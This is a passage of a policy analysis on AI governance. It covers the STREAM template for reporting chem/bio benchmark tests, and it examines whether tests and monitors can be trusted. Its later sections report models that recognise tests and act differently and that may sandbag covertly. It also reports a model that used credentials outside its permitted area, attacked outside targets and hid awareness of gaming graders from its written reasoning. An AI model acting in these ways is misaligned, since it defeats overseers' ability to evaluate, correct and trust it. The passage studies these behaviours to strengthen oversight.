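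Distillation lets a model inherit abilities without inheriting the compute. Suppose the imaginary developer's 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion private tokens, and the developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Under the EU's rules, the smaller model's total is

(2 × 4 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12) + (6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12) = 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than half the EU's threshold, although the smaller model learned from one well above it. Only tests can show how much of the larger model's ability the smaller one acquired.

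Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute for each one. A 500-token answer from a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as many operations and may be much better, but the total training compute on the form stays the same.

Total training compute also does not reflect a product's safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model. Fable blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, while approved organisations can use Mythos for such work. The two products pose different risks to the public, but a compute field would contain the same number for both.

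*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* also reported signs in 2025 that pre-training was approaching a limit, partly because good training text was running short. Such a limit would have made compute thresholds much less useful. But companies still plan large runs, including one that Anthropic postponed in November 2026, and compute remains one of the few indicators available before a model exists. It is reasonable to use compute to choose which models to test first, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

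### STREAM, a template for test results

Officials who need test results also need to know how the developer got them. STREAM, introduced in *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a template for reporting *benchmark* tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They built it from an earlier checklist, and it covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The three lead authors each wrote a draft, merged the drafts, and revised the text after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then tried a late version on two real reports, which led to further clarifications.

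The template has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | Example of what the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were and how graders marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on and how testers tried to get the best performance |
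| Performance | 3 | Average or best score, margin of error and number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did and who they were |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it tools, better instructions or several attempts. It matters because a low score may only show that the testers made too little effort. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that such techniques could each raise a model's benchmark scores to those of a much larger model. This is another reason training compute predicts ability poorly.

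A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and otherwise none. To keep developers from earning points with empty phrases, McCaslin and colleagues ask about the question-writers' experience and whether someone independently reviewed the answers, rather than just whether the report describes how the developer made a test. The information must appear in the report itself so that readers don't have to search other papers. A three-page form lists the items for developers to fill in.

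In one sample entry, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to more tests. Because the developer set the threshold before seeing the result, readers would notice if it changed the threshold afterwards.

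Some details could help an attacker. A developer may leave these out if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. The reader then relies on someone who has seen the missing details and does not work for the developer.

STREAM assesses only the reporting of a test, so a developer could run a weak test, describe it fully and get a perfect score. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They intend a full description to let outside experts see when a test is weak. That works if experts read the report, but an official who sees only the total score could mistake it for a safety rating.

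### How real reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so the comparison used 23. Of these, 16 were each partly or fully met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none.

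Scores for individual tests were lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. All three companies could therefore improve their reports by copying one another.

Accurate figures can still give readers the wrong impression. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. After OpenAI published its report, the test's makers recommended a harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35, so the easier version had probably hidden a real improvement.

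Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini was ahead of experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

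None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive parts of a sample question, and think publishing only one would do little to help later models learn the test. They also accept that developers may find it hard to specify in advance how they will weigh many kinds of evidence.

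These results come from a small, ageing sample. All three authors also helped write STREAM, and judging whether a report meets a criterion takes some discretion. They reduced the effect of this discretion by having two analysts assess most tests independently and showing their findings to the companies.

At least one of these gaps seems to persist. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, expert graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce biology work done with its help, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached its next biology threshold, but complained that nobody knew what number would have reached it.

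Human baselines are also becoming less useful for ruling out danger. In April 2026 SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risks, tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both versions outscored every expert on its fixed question sets, while their results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. A developer whose model outscores the experts cannot use that result to show that the model lacks expert knowledge. It needs slower studies of what people achieve with the model's help, which the first version of STREAM does not cover.

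### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly documented test may fail to predict a model's behaviour if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning about false safety claims. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but a model might learn to behave better under test without anyone at its developer intending it.

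Developers usually look for this by searching a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. The figures in OpenAI's card for Astra vary greatly with the setting:

| Setting | Model | Share of samples with such remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high effort | Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum effort | Astra | 50.6% |
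| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

"Effort" here means how much reasoning the testers asked the model to do. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given so much awareness and so little time to test. OpenAI writes that when a model reasons during a test about how people will grade or monitor it, the results can be treated much like those from a test the model saw during training.

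In a simulation, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI staff, and counted serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags, about 53 per cent fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Those cases therefore do not explain the improvement, but OpenAI could not remove cases in which a model recognised the test without writing that it had.

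Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it had recognised that the environment was fake, the result would be weaker evidence of danger in the real world. The institute did not know whether this was the case and was running further experiments.

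Anthropic has the same difficulty. Help Net Security reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the permitted area in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A form should therefore report how often a model expresses this suspicion next to how often it misbehaves, because a reader who saw only the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent would be too confident in the improvement.

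*Sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder still to record. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model tried to do this covertly. Even an honest entry of "none detected" would therefore be weak evidence that a model had not sandbagged.

### What interpretability adds

*Interpretability* researchers study a model's internal activity to work out what it represents, so they can sometimes detect things the model does not write down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. This matters because a model that misunderstands a rule may need clearer instructions, whereas one that knowingly breaks it needs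 different training.

According to the same card, the model's reasoning about being graded is significant and does not always appear in its text. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the card, reports hidden awareness in about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding environments where models are likely to exploit the grader. This awareness mainly affected how the model presented its work, not the code. A form that collected only the model's written remarks would have missed nearly all of these cases.

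Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic looks for internal activity associated with being tested, suppresses it and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If a model misbehaved in 2 per cent of ordinary tests but in 9 per cent after researchers suppressed that activity, the ordinary rate would probably understate how often it misbehaves in real use. A template could include both rates and a description of the method.

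Such a field would still be hard to interpret. Suppressing one pattern of activity may disturb others, so some of the difference between the two rates could come from damage to the model. If the rates are equal, researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern, since they mainly find what they look for. Companies have no agreed unit or standard method, so their figures would not be comparable.

Despite these problems, internal evidence may become more important as written reasoning becomes less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought contained less incriminating information than its predecessor's, partly because they were shorter. If the trend continues, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its present systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating ways to monitor internal activity instead. A template that required chain-of-thought monitoring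 could soon be collecting reassuring results from a method that no longer worked well.

### Inspecting the model as well as the documents

Most interpretability results come from the developer, because outsiders usually do not have the weights. What inspectors can learn depends on the access they get:

| Access | What an inspector can examine |
|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the developer's claims are complete and consistent |
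| The model with its usual safeguards | What an ordinary customer could get it to do |
| The model with filters off, or with its chain of thought visible | Underlying abilities and written signs of test awareness |
| The weights | Internal activity, and how further training changes the model |

Recent tests show that an evaluator's access affects what it can measure. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for a week, and OpenAI switched off the API's biology filters, so SecureBio could measure more of the model's biology knowledge. Apollo had a near-final version of Astra for three days, including two days of high-volume access with the model's chain of thought visible. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

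An inspector with the weights could repeat the developer's interpretability experiments and try others. The inspector could also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which would show what someone who stole the weights might get from it. These checks are worthwhile because a developer has a commercial interest in a good result, and outsiders may notice something that its staff overlooked.

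The main objection to copying the weights for inspection is security, because every extra copy is another target for thieves. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's saved weights and restricts access to them. Inspectors could avoid making copies by working on site with the company's own machines, as embedded evaluators would. That would protect the weights better, but the company would control the equipment, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that they were examining the model customers use.

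Access to a model's weights would not let government inspectors read what nobody can yet interpret. They would have the same imperfect methods as the developer, and probably fewer specialists and less time. For some risks, a guaranteed month of testing with the filters off might be more useful than three days with the weights. The European Commission already has the power to test general-purpose models, so the EU's harder problem may be finding the staff.

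A form can record the conditions of external testers' access to a model, because these are known facts. The developer can state which version each tester received, for how many days, with which safeguards, and whether the tester saw the chain of thought or the weights. Testers can confirm or dispute those entries. This would be more useful than a box marked "externally evaluated", which could describe anything from a weekend of ordinary use to months inside the company.

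Inspectors with the weights would also still need documents. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, from METR, includes guidance on whether training may have suppressed evidence of a worse problem. For example, if a developer repeatedly penalises a model for mentioning tests, the model might recognise them just as often but stop mentioning them. To check for this, an inspector needs to know what the developer rewarded and penalised at each stage of training, which nobody can reliably work out from the finished weights. Only the training records could confirm OpenAI's statement that it designed two of its tests after Astra's training had ended and did not use one of them in training.
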